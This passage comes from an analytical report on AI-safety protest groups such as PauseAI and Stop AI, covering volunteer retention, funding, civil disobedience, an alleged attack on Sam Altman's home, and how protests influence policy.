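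Many former members were exhausted. They felt guilty about dropping tasks and struggled to find anyone to take over. Some had overworked because they enjoyed it, and one compared the group to a carnival, which is tiring to live in every day. Pressure at work, illness in the family and the Covid-19 pandemic made things worse.

Those who stayed also had doubts about the protests, but they expected less or were prepared to wait longer. Some were satisfied if a protest made a few passive people pay attention. Others thought of earlier movements that had struggled for decades before anything changed. Several said they had a moral duty to act whatever the result. They also took breaks, and they valued the group's habit of starting meetings by asking how everyone was, which made it easier to turn down work.

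Friendship helped people cope with arrests, online threats and disapproving relatives. But many former members left despite having good friends in the group, because they no longer believed it was effective. One of them had joined to work out how social movements could save the planet, and described this motivation as "nerdier" than other people's.

Within a single group, then, expressive motives, such as wanting to belong or to act on one's morals, seem to last longer than instrumental ones. People who protest to state a conviction do so at every protest, even if ten years pass without the law that others in the group joined to win.

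The evidence for this is weak. The interviewees were explaining their own past decisions, and those who left may have said the campaign wasn't working because that sounds more respectable than getting bored. Current members also said they had come to care less about results as their moral motives grew stronger, so those motives may be as much a result of staying as a reason for it.

The pandemic also makes the two groups hard to compare. The interviews took place in the winter and spring of 2022. The former members had left an average of 2.1 years earlier, around the beginning of 2020, close to when Covid-19 stopped in-person meetings. Some of the former members might still belong if they had joined a few years earlier or later.

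The desire to achieve a campaign's goal can also keep people going while success looks near. Eklöf and colleagues cite a study by Cohen-Eick and others that followed activists over time. Activists who thought their movement was close to achieving its aim were more likely to continue, as were those who weren't exhausted.

Some people who leave a group keep working for its cause. Three of the 13 former members still worked on climate change through party politics or journalism. A person with an instrumental motive may be quicker to leave a group that isn't working, and may do more good elsewhere. A group whose members have all learned to be content with small results could keep using a tactic long after it has failed.

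### Going once and going again

Interviews can't show whether friendships keep people active or result from their being active. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier Hong Kong turnout experiment, tested this in a study published in 2021. They offered randomly chosen students money to go to the 1 July march in 2017 and collect information for estimating crowd size. They also varied how many students in the same year of the same degree course received the offer. Then they looked at who went to the 2018 march, which they didn't pay students to attend.

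Students who had received the offer in 2017 were more likely to march again in 2018, but only if enough of their classmates had received it too. Because the researchers chose the students at random, prior differences in commitment are unlikely to explain the result. It suggests that attending a protest can lead people to return if they go with others they see regularly, but that attendance by itself isn't enough.

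Attending one march a year is a weak test of persistence, and Hong Kong's march belonged to a large, established movement. Still, the experiment suggests that AI campaigns may struggle to keep people they recruit through news stories. Someone who signs up alone after reading about Jacob Coxon's resignation is more like a student who got the offer when few classmates did. A campaign might keep more recruits by grouping people from the same town or workplace before their first protest.

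The political scientist Hahrie Han draws a related distinction between mobilising and organising in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). Mobilising means getting as many people as possible to do something, usually something easy, while organising means teaching people to take responsibility and lead others. Han compared more and less active local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, and found that the most active chapters did both.

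A supporter who uses PauseAI's tool to email a politician in under a minute has helped, but she hasn't met anyone, and nobody will notice if she doesn't do it again. If she agrees to run a leaflet stall with three other people, she gets to know them, and they need her to turn up. She may also learn enough to run the next stall with three new people. However, Han's comparison can't prove that organising causes the activity, because keen members are easier to organise.

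### PauseAI's money and structure

PauseAI tries to do what Han describes. Da Rui and Fournes want each local leader to train others to lead, and say that volunteers stay when they have a clearly defined task of their own. In PauseAI's first years, some local groups ended because one or two people became busy or moved away. The German branch now tries to make sure that each local group could survive losing its leader.

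A leadership team of about twenty people used to set the international organisation's direction, with different members attending each meeting. Since December 2025, the organisation has had a small paid executive team, led by Maxime Fournes, that reports to a board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma.

PauseAI's national groups form a federation. They all adopt the same charter documents, public positions and code of conduct, but make most other decisions themselves. Each group uses the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. The central organisation also planned to take control of the groups' web domains and social media accounts, but hadn't finished doing so by mid-2026.

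This structure deals with several of the complaints from former members of a group in Sweden with no hierarchy, who disliked its unclear decisions and unofficial leaders. But some of them had also found the lack of hierarchy inspiring, and PauseAI's structure gives some of that up. Its local volunteers have to pass important press requests up to the centre, for example. The centre also can't make a local group keep meeting, although it can stop the group from using the name.

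Money was a more immediate problem. PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year, and its funds were expected to run out in October 2026. In their mid-2026 appeal to donors, da Rui and Fournes said the organisation needed $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and two annual conferences, and about $1 million to expand as planned. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than the whole federation could take in.

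These figures come from a fundraising appeal, whose writers had reason to emphasise both PauseAI's achievements and how close it was to closing. But exaggerating a shortage of money rarely helps an organisation, because its volunteers and allies also read the appeals.

PauseAI was still active after October, at least in Britain, where its branch held the march of 21 November. But national branches can operate without the international body. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll. The march therefore doesn't show that the international body found the money. It may have raised what it needed, received a smaller grant or cut its staff. If it closed, the stronger branches could survive, but new ones would lose much of the training and support they depend on.

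### Who funds grassroots groups

Other grassroots groups were also short of money. On 25 November 2026, Vael Gates, founder of the grassroots group Humans in Control, published *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a round-up of such groups and their needs. Gates (2026) calls them very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Most groups wrote their own entries and nobody independently checked their claims, so the round-up is useful for learning what groups want but is poor evidence of which ones deserve support.

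Gates argues that a shortage of money also makes groups timid, because people worried about next month's rent don't plan ambitious campaigns. The round-up urges donors to give within weeks, but acknowledges that moving money and then getting results from it both take time. A grant made during a surge of interest may therefore arrive after most of the new recruits have lost interest, so a group would need the money before the surge, when it has the least to show donors.

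Donors may soon have much more to give. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich as their companies go public, and some of them to spend the money on AI politics. He worries that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to use it. Protest groups could easily miss out, since donors may not want to fund protests outside their former workplaces. But Pull the Plug's organisers told Formosa Deportiva that their anonymous backer works in the AI industry.

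Money from the industry also ties the campaigns' survival to the industry's success. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, have much of their wealth in AI. One person he consulted replied that the field might then need less money, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That may be true of research into controlling new models, but it's less true of a campaign that has just won a pause and needs to defend it while its donors are losing much of their wealth.

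### What a surge leaves behind

PauseAI's own figures show the size of its 2026 surge in recruits. The figure for the period before the Hugging Face attack is an estimate based on the 200 applications a month cited in PauseAI's funding appeal. It is consistent with Formosa Deportiva's report that sign-ups doubled after the attack.

| Period in 2026 | Volunteer sign-ups a week | Compared with before |
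|---|---|---|
| Before the Hugging Face attack | about 50 | |
| After the attack | about 100 | 2 times |
| Week of Coxon's warning | 681 | about 14 times |

PauseAI received more applications in one week than it normally did in three months, a few weeks before its money was due to run out. Fournes added that many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give more time to the cause, which may have been as valuable as the new applications.

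The pollster David Shor, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem usually fades. An alarming event makes people notice the problem and expect a quick solution. They then discover how much a solution would require, become discouraged or bored, and move on to another issue, often with the problem unsolved. Attention to AI may not follow this pattern exactly, because new incidents keep happening. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, predicts that future incidents will cause further sudden rises in concern. But people could also get used to these incidents.

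Whether a surge makes an organisation permanently larger depends on what happens to the recruits. In an invented example, a group has 400 active volunteers. Each month 200 people apply, 40 of them become active, and 10% of the active volunteers, also 40 people, leave, so the group stays the same size. Then, for one month, frightening news raises applications to 1,000.

| What happens next | Active just after the surge | A year later | Two years later |
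|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of applicants become active, as usual | 560 | 445 | 413 |
| The group can't cope, and only one applicant in twenty becomes active | 410 | 403 | 401 |
| A fifth become active, and some of them become organisers who bring in 10 extra active volunteers every month | 560 | 517 | 505 |
| A fifth become active, but overwork raises departures to 12% a month | 560 | 382 | 344 |

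In the long run, the group's size settles at the number of people who become active each month divided by the share who leave each month. A surge that changes neither number will fade, even if the group handles it well. In the third case, the group gains organisers and settles at 500 (50 divided by 10%), though it must replace organisers when they leave. In the last case, the surge leaves the group smaller than before. Real surges may fade faster than in these cases, because newcomers probably leave sooner than people who have been active for years.

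The example leaves out volunteers who recruit their friends. If every hundred volunteers recruited 12 more a month and 10 quit, the group would grow even without a surge, and a surge would leave it permanently larger than it would otherwise have been. PauseAI is counting on this kind of growth. If every hundred recruited only five, the surge would still fade, but more slowly.

The reported sign-up figures end at the peak, so they can't show which case is closest to PauseAI's. Protests continued elsewhere. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers one that was part of a nationwide day of protest in October. However, long-standing activists could have filled these protests without September's recruits. A better measure would be how many of the 681 had attended a meeting by December.

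Some recruits also had to choose between organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* told American readers that joining PauseAI was "slightly complicated" because the international and American groups had recently fallen out. People who sign up because of a news story may not care enough to work out which group to join.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is signing up supporters for a march on Washington without requiring them to act immediately. It will hold the march only if 100,000 people pledge to come. This spares early supporters a disappointing turnout, but they can lose interest while they wait. Someone frightened enough to sign in September may not want to travel the following summer.

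### Deadlines, fear and fatalism

AI campaigners often expect to have very little time. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an appeal from late 2026, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rodriguez warns that people could lose the ability to control AI within 12 to 18 months. She says she would rather work normal hours and think about having a second child, but she couldn't live with herself if she spent what might be the last year that way. In Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, one of the November marchers says experts are warning of superintelligence within as little as one or two years.

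A short deadline is a good reason to join now, but it also encourages people to work at a pace they can't sustain. Some former Extinction Rebellion members had planned on a short, intense effort. One thought the group was designed to attract many people within six months, not to last for years.

Suppose that a volunteer can work 60 hours a week for one year before burning out, or 30 hours a week for five years. The intense year produces twice as much useful work if only the first year counts, but the steady pace produces two and a half times as much if all five do. The intense year is therefore the better choice only if she is more than 75% sure that work after the first year will be too late. An hour's work may be worth more now than later, which would lower that figure. Rodriguez herself says there may be more time.

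Nobody knows how campaigners will react if 2028 arrives and people are still in control. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known research on failed predictions, Leon Festinger and colleagues claimed that members of a small group tried harder to win converts after the great flood they expected in December 1954 didn't come. But Thomas Kelly examined Festinger's papers for a 2025 article and concluded that members had soon abandoned their beliefs and that the researchers had interfered with the group. So there is little reason to think a missed deadline would make a campaign stronger.

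Most AI forecasts are less definite than a prediction of a flood on a particular day. If a campaigner says there is a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2028 and none happens, she hasn't been proved wrong. But her listeners may remember only the year and trust her less next time.

Fear brings people into campaigns, but it can also leave them believing that nothing they do will matter. Emma, the bartender who joined Pull the Plug, told Formosa Deportiva that it's easy to "fall into a spiral that it's too late". Da Rui and Fournes call this fatalism self-fulfilling, because nobody will try to stop a race that everyone believes is unstoppable. In the joining formula, a fatalist still thinks that preventing extinction would be enormously valuable (B) but puts the chance of making a difference (p) at zero.

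People with an instrumental motive should be the most likely to quit for this reason. Some of the Swedes who stayed had avoided fatalism by refusing to think that it could become too late to act on climate change, since even slow progress would prevent some of the damage. This view is harder to take of extinction, which can't be partly prevented. People who fear that AI will kill everyone can still value a delay or a smaller chance of extinction, but they can't see a small fall in a probability, so they will have few visible successes to keep them going.

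The surge seems to have given some campaigners hope. Fournes said the news had made him think that "we could actually survive this situation", because so many people were waking up. If his hope depends on growth, he may lose it in a year when sign-ups return to normal.

### Early success and the nuclear freeze

Campaigns can also lose people when they appear to have won. In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like the conditional pause, the nuclear freeze was simple to explain and didn't ask either side to stop alone. In June 1982, up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park, about a thousand times the highest estimate for any of the AI marches in London or San Francisco.

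In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Within weeks it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 President Reagan began to speak more gently about the Soviet Union, and in November he easily beat Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. The campaign shrank quickly, although most Americans still told pollsters they supported a freeze. In 1987 what was left of the campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group.

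The political scientist David Meyer has argued that politicians absorbed the nuclear freeze movement by adopting the word "freeze" but weakening the demand, which let supporters feel that Congress was dealing with the problem. But the campaign may also have declined because Reagan's change of tone made people less afraid, or because Mondale's defeat convinced activists that they couldn't win. All of this happened within about two years, so this case alone can't show how much each contributed.

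AI campaigners already have several partial successes that could have the same effect. Rodriguez lists a California law that makes the largest AI companies report how they manage serious risks, the companies' agreement to let in independent evaluators, and proposals in Congress to slow frontier AI. Stop the AI Race is especially vulnerable because it would win its original demand if every chief executive promised a conditional pause, even if no company stopped training models.

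Laws and policies can also be reversed after campaigners stop paying attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share some information about their models, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. According to Transformer, by late 2025 President Trump had cancelled the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. A movement that had disbanded in 2024 because it thought it had won could not have opposed these changes.

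AI may be less likely than the arms race to drop out of public view after a symbolic victory. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, which gave people a real reason to worry less. A non-binding resolution on AI wouldn't stop companies from releasing more capable models, one of which could cause another incident like the Hugging Face attack. That would bring in another surge of recruits, but only an organisation that had survived the quiet period could train them.

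## Splits, civil disobedience and violence

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a couple of years may become a fatalist or decide that marches and letters are too slow. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took the second view in 2024. They wanted PauseAI to break the law, and when it refused, they founded Stop AI. By the end of 2025, Stop AI had expelled Kirchner and warned the police about him.

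### Why lawful tactics can seem too slow

Suppose a campaigner thinks lobbying could win a treaty in five years. Lobbying is worth her time if she expects superintelligence in ten years, but if she expects it in two, the treaty would come too late to prevent the catastrophe. Blocking a company's door would then be the better option even if it had only a tiny chance of working. The usual deterrents, such as the damage a criminal record can do to a career, also matter less to her if she expects to die soon.

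The same reasoning, taken further, can seem to justify violence. Transformer suggested that a radicalised young man might see an attack on an AI executive as the lesser evil, like diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

The comparison fails because pulling the lever in the trolley problem is certain to save the others, while attacking an executive is not. His company would replace him, its rivals would carry on, and the attack could discredit everyone who wants a pause. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a pause would cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, and an attack lowers the chance of getting a pause from 5% to 4%. The attack then raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which is eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Nobody could estimate the real numbers well, least of all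 a frightened person working alone.

Most campaigners probably never make this calculation, because they think it is wrong to kill people. At a vigil that Stop AI held in late 2025, members prayed for the employees of AI companies, whose lives one speaker called "sacred and important too". No survey shows how many people who fear extinction would accept violence. But more than 134,000 people have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and there are very few reported cases of alleged violence.

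Transformer reports that Émile Torres, a critic of AI safety who later supported Stop AI, warned in 2025 that people in the field might start talking about force, and mostly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international agreement. He was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, which is very different from one person attacking another, but a frightened reader could remember only the bombing.

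### Stop AI, from the split to the trial

PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI, which attracted people who found PauseAI too cautious. In February 2025, a Stop AI protester got on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic.

On 22 February 2025, members chained shut the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. According to prosecutors, the protesters refused to move after police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*).

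Reichstadter left Stop AI that August after internal disputes, according to Morgan (2026) in UnHerd. In the autumn the remaining members elected Matthew Hall as their new leader. He wanted to talk about more than extinction because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

Kirchner apparently thought the group was abandoning its message. He walked out of a planning meeting in November, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. Hall says that when the group refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head and told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". According to Morgan, Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him. The group announced that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It also said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco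 offices, but no attack followed.

Kirchner disappeared, missed a court date, and was still missing in July 2026. The allegations come from the group that expelled him, and he has not publicly given his side, so it's impossible to say what he intended. Friends told reporters that he had been under great stress and was afraid AI would hurt his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, urged people to find him and to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

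The blockade came to trial in 2026. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties and one of Stop AI's organisers, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer would use the necessity defence, which excuses someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The defendant usually has to show that the harm was imminent and that she had no reasonable legal way to prevent it. The jury therefore had to consider whether lawful tactics were enough, which was much the same question that had split PauseAI.

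Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher who had signed the pause letter, testified for her. The jury rejected the defence and found her guilty of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF, in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, that the judge later dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on 14 August 2026.

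The verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought AI was safe. They could have believed everything Russell told them and still concluded that locking a door in San Francisco wouldn't prevent extinction, or that Kaufmyn could have protested on the pavement instead.

David Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher who founded a group to inform the public about AI's risks, said Kaufmyn, a protester sentenced to jail, could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk" (NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*). Parks became famous partly because tens of thousands of people boycotted Montgomery's buses for more than a year after her arrest, whereas about 20 protesters gathered at City Hall when Stop AI announced Kaufmyn's sentence.

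Fear of AI can't fully explain why these activists broke the law, because they had used similar tactics for other causes. Kaufmyn had served short jail terms for earlier protests, including some about nuclear disarmament. In 2022 Reichstadter went on hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she saw opposing AI as standing up to the corporations that run the world, a view she could hold without believing that catastrophe was near.

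Stop AI has begun to change its target. It started demonstrating outside City Hall even before the court order because, as Kaufmyn put it, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". Other people have taken direct action against OpenAI. In August 2026, 13 students occupied its Washington office for two hours before being hauled out, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

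### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025, soon after leaving Stop AI, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately and repair the harm their work had already done. His demands of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, were narrower. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and call for an end to AI development.

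A few days later Michaël Trazzi began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London to get Demis Hassabis to commit to a conditional pause. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, then stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". The strikes got press coverage, but neither company responded, Morgan reports.

Meeting Reichstadter would have taken only an hour of Amodei's time, but Anthropic may have feared that it would encourage other people to endanger themselves outside its offices. The company also had little reason to give in. A government is responsible for the health of a prisoner on hunger strike, and people will blame it if he dies. Anthropic had no such responsibility for a man on the pavement, so the strike could pressure the company only if many people were watching and sympathised.

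Four months after the strike, Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

The two men responded differently to the companies' silence. Trazzi started organising lawful marches. Reichstadter kept acting independently and told Morgan that he was looking for "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back", not trying to reach everybody. In November 2025, outside the court where he faced charges over the OpenAI protests, he said he was willing to go to jail for his beliefs (KALW (2025)).

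### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Nobody was injured. Authorities allege that he travelled to California intending to kill Altman and was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

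State prosecutors charged him with eight offences, including two counts of attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges. In April his lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026)). He pleaded not guilty to the attempted murder and attempted arson charges in May, AP reported. In July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was receiving treatment. He was awaiting a preliminary hearing set for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet ruled on his guilt.

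Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous" (OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026)). PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally". Stop AI also condemned it and said that, as far as it knew, nobody involved had ever been associated with the group (Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026)). Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would discourage further attacks.

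Some people on social media were delighted. Instagram users asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail, and someone on Reddit joked about pouring cocktails. Transformer contrasted these reactions with the prompt condemnation from people who work on AI. But a few comments picked by a journalist can't show how many people approved. Posting a joke also takes little effort, and most of those who joked may not want anyone to repeat the attack.

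Transformer doubts Nirit Weiss-Blatt's theory that extinction warnings radicalise people. It points out that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence against oil executives that her theory predicts, and argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. The comparison with climate is imperfect because most climate damage builds up slowly and has many causes, whereas AI campaigners often blame a few named executives and expect disaster within years. But the April case is only weak evidence for Weiss-Blatt's theory. If the defence is right about the psychosis, the suspect's fear of AI may have shaped its content without causing it.

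### What disruption does to public support

In 2020 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on how a group's tactics affect support for it. Participants learned about either a moderate protest or a more extreme one for the same cause. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion, and the more extreme tactics included blocking a highway and vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its tactics were more extreme, and in five they also supported the cause itself less. Their existing politics made little difference. Participants seem to have found the extreme tactics immoral and therefore identified less with the protesters.

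In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied the radical flank effect, which is how a radical group affects support for moderate groups in the same movement. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and about a second group whose tactics and demands were each either moderate or radical. The description of the first group stayed the same. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and people identified with it and supported it more. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

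These results are compatible. If they apply to AI, a blockade by Stop AI should make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI more popular. But the 2020 experiments suggest that the blockade could also reduce support for a pause, the demand the two groups share.

Evidence from real protests is weaker. In a 2024 paper, Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues at Social Change Lab reported a survey of 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part. But everyone in the country could have heard about the protest, so the researchers had no comparison group. A United Nations climate summit also took place that week and may have increased both awareness and support.

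Disruption seems less helpful when researchers ask people about it directly. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from the same month, 46% of Americans said disruptive climate protests made them less supportive of efforts to deal with climate change, and only 13% said the protests made them more supportive. People are poor judges of what will persuade them, as the Facebook test with Extinction Rebellion showed, so this result may exaggerate how much disruption reduces support.

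AI groups may not benefit in the same way as Friends of the Earth. People can contrast a moderate group with a radical one only if they know the two are separate. Friends of the Earth has been well known in Britain for decades, and the 2022 experiments described both groups to every participant. Few people could explain how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, and the similar names make the groups easy to confuse. Someone who reads that "AI protesters" blocked an office may blame both, and PauseAI would then suffer the loss of support that Feinberg and colleagues found.

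An alleged attempt to kill someone is also far more serious than blocking a road. The 2022 experiments included violent tactics, but participants only read about them and saw no photograph of the intended victim's family. Nobody has measured how the April attack affected support for AI regulation. The San Francisco march that July was at least as large as the one in March, so the attack didn't visibly stop people from marching. But marchers are already committed, and the attack is more likely to have affected people who were undecided.

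These experiments also leave out employees. Campaigners want people inside OpenAI to speak up or resign, but staff who have been through a lockdown because of an alleged threat may be less willing to talk to protesters, even those from a group that has always obeyed the law.

### Safeguards and how they performed

Campaign groups use several methods to keep violence out, and most of them have faced at least one real test.

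| Safeguard | Who used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct against violence and lawbreaking | PauseAI | People who wanted direct action left and founded Stop AI |
| Refusing to work with another group | PauseAI US, towards Stop AI | It could deny any connection when Stop AI made the news |
| Monitoring a public forum | PauseAI | One "ambiguous" message from the April suspect, but no clear warning |
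| Expulsion | Stop AI | Kirchner lost his membership, then disappeared |
| Warning police and companies | Stop AI | OpenAI locked down its offices and no attack followed |
| Parting with a spokesperson | Center for AI Safety | John Sherman left soon after the Center hired him |

PauseAI's code has made clear to members what will get them expelled, and no report links any of its organisers to violence. But the code also led those most impatient with lawful protest to gather in a separate group, where PauseAI could no longer influence them. The evidence doesn't show whether letting them stay and block doors would have kept them among more moderate people or drawn some of those people into breaking the law.

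Refusing to ally with another group protects a group's reputation only if outsiders notice the refusal. Journalists still reported that Stop AI's founders had met through PauseAI, and Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI later accused.

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement, because clips had surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. The Center showed that it wouldn't tolerate such talk, but it didn't silence Sherman, who soon launched his own organisation.

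Monitoring a forum is unlikely to identify an attacker in advance. Suppose one of a forum's 10,000 members will become violent, and moderators flag him along with 1% of the others. They then have 101 suspicious people and no way to tell which one is dangerous. Police can't investigate a hundred people for ambiguous jokes, and a group that reported them all would soon drive members away. Moderators can still ask a frightened person how he is doing, which does no harm if he isn't dangerous.

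Stop AI had better information because its members knew Kirchner and had heard what he allegedly said. Expelling him made the group's position clear but ended its regular contact with him, so his friends could no longer watch for signs of trouble at meetings. Warning police and companies partly made up for this. The warning may have prevented an attack, or he may never have planned one. It was reasonable either way, given what the members say they had heard, but it also meant publicly accusing a man who may have needed help.

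Since then, Kaufmyn told Morgan, the group has worked on its internal culture with advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, which encourages activists to look after one another. That could help a struggling member before the group has to expel him. It doesn't protect everyone, though, since many of the former Extinction Rebellion members in the Swedish study were exhausted when they left.

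## How campaigns affect law, elections and company decisions

A campaign can stay peaceful, keep its volunteers and draw large crowds without influencing laws, elections or company decisions. Several steps have to follow a march before it leads to a working law or policy. People have to notice the campaign (attention), and legislators or company managers have to start discussing the problem (a place on the agenda). Politicians then have to believe that enough voters will remember what they did about it (a visible constituency). Legislators or companies then have to act, for example by voting or making a commitment (a decision). Finally, somebody has to check whether companies comply and penalise those that don't (enforcement).

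British campaigners have got AI safety onto Parliament's agenda. In December 2025 MPs debated it in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they can't pass laws. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI in February 2026 but, according to da Rui and Fournes, said she couldn't act without public support.

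A campaign has to get through every step, so the chances multiply. Five steps with a 50% chance each give about 3% overall. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group imagines a serious AI disaster that brings a million people to Westminster and makes the prime minister open negotiations on a pause. A reader replied with rough odds that multiply to 0.5%: 50% that PauseAI's marches keep growing as they have, 10% that such a disaster happens, and 10% that the government then acts. The numbers are guesses, but we can use them to see where extra effort would help most. Raising either 10% chance to 20% would double the total, while raising the 50% chance to 60% would increase it by only a fifth.

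### Tilly's four signals

Politicians can't see why people march. They can only see what the marchers do, and Charles Tilly's four signals describe what they look for:

- Worthiness: the protesters seem to deserve a hearing, for example because they are orderly or have clergy and respected professionals among them.
- Unity: they carry the same banners, chant the same words and ask for the same thing.
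- Numbers: many people march, sign or write.
- Commitment: they accept a cost, such as standing in the rain or going to jail.

An act that strengthens one signal can weaken another. Wynd Kaufmyn's jail sentence showed commitment, but some legislators will think less of a campaigner with a criminal record. The illustrator who spent six hours on her flag in London also showed commitment, but its slogan, "AI is the thief of everything", doesn't ask for a pause. A minister who saw it beside a PauseAI placard would have received two different messages. PauseAI's one-minute email tool increases numbers, but a politician who knows how little time each message took will learn less about the sender's commitment. Da Rui and Fournes rely on experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person to show worthiness.

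Marches that bring together groups with different aims draw more people but may be less united. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug were equally represented among the 300 or so people at the February 2026 march. A minister could have seen 300 people who were worried about AI, or about 150 who wanted a pause. The reader who questioned PauseAI UK's odds made the same point about its claim that its protests double in size every seven months. He estimated that about 20, 20, 40 and 150 people were asking for a pause at four protests between 2023 and 2026, and he didn't think this was clearly a doubling every seven months. Even at the claimed rate, growing from a thousand marchers to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years.

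In an experiment published in 2017, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news items about a protest, edited to vary Tilly's four signals, which are the demonstrators' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. The signals affected how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do about it. Numbers and unity had the largest effects.

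This makes it harder to choose between a broad march and a narrow one, because organisers have to trade the two signals that worked best against each other. The experiment doesn't show how many extra marchers would make up for a second demand. It also measured what politicians said just after watching a news item, with no lobbyist arguing the other side.

### What proof would require

Protests are usually largest where many people already agree with them. If a district has a big march and its representative later votes the way the marchers wanted, the march may have persuaded her, or she may have been following opinions her constituents already held.

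In a 2013 paper, Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used the weather to separate these explanations. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in hundreds of places on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. It rained on some of them. Rain keeps people at home but doesn't depend on how conservative a town is, so it made some rallies smaller roughly at random. The researchers also allowed for how likely rain was in each place at that time of year, because rainier regions may differ politically from dry ones.

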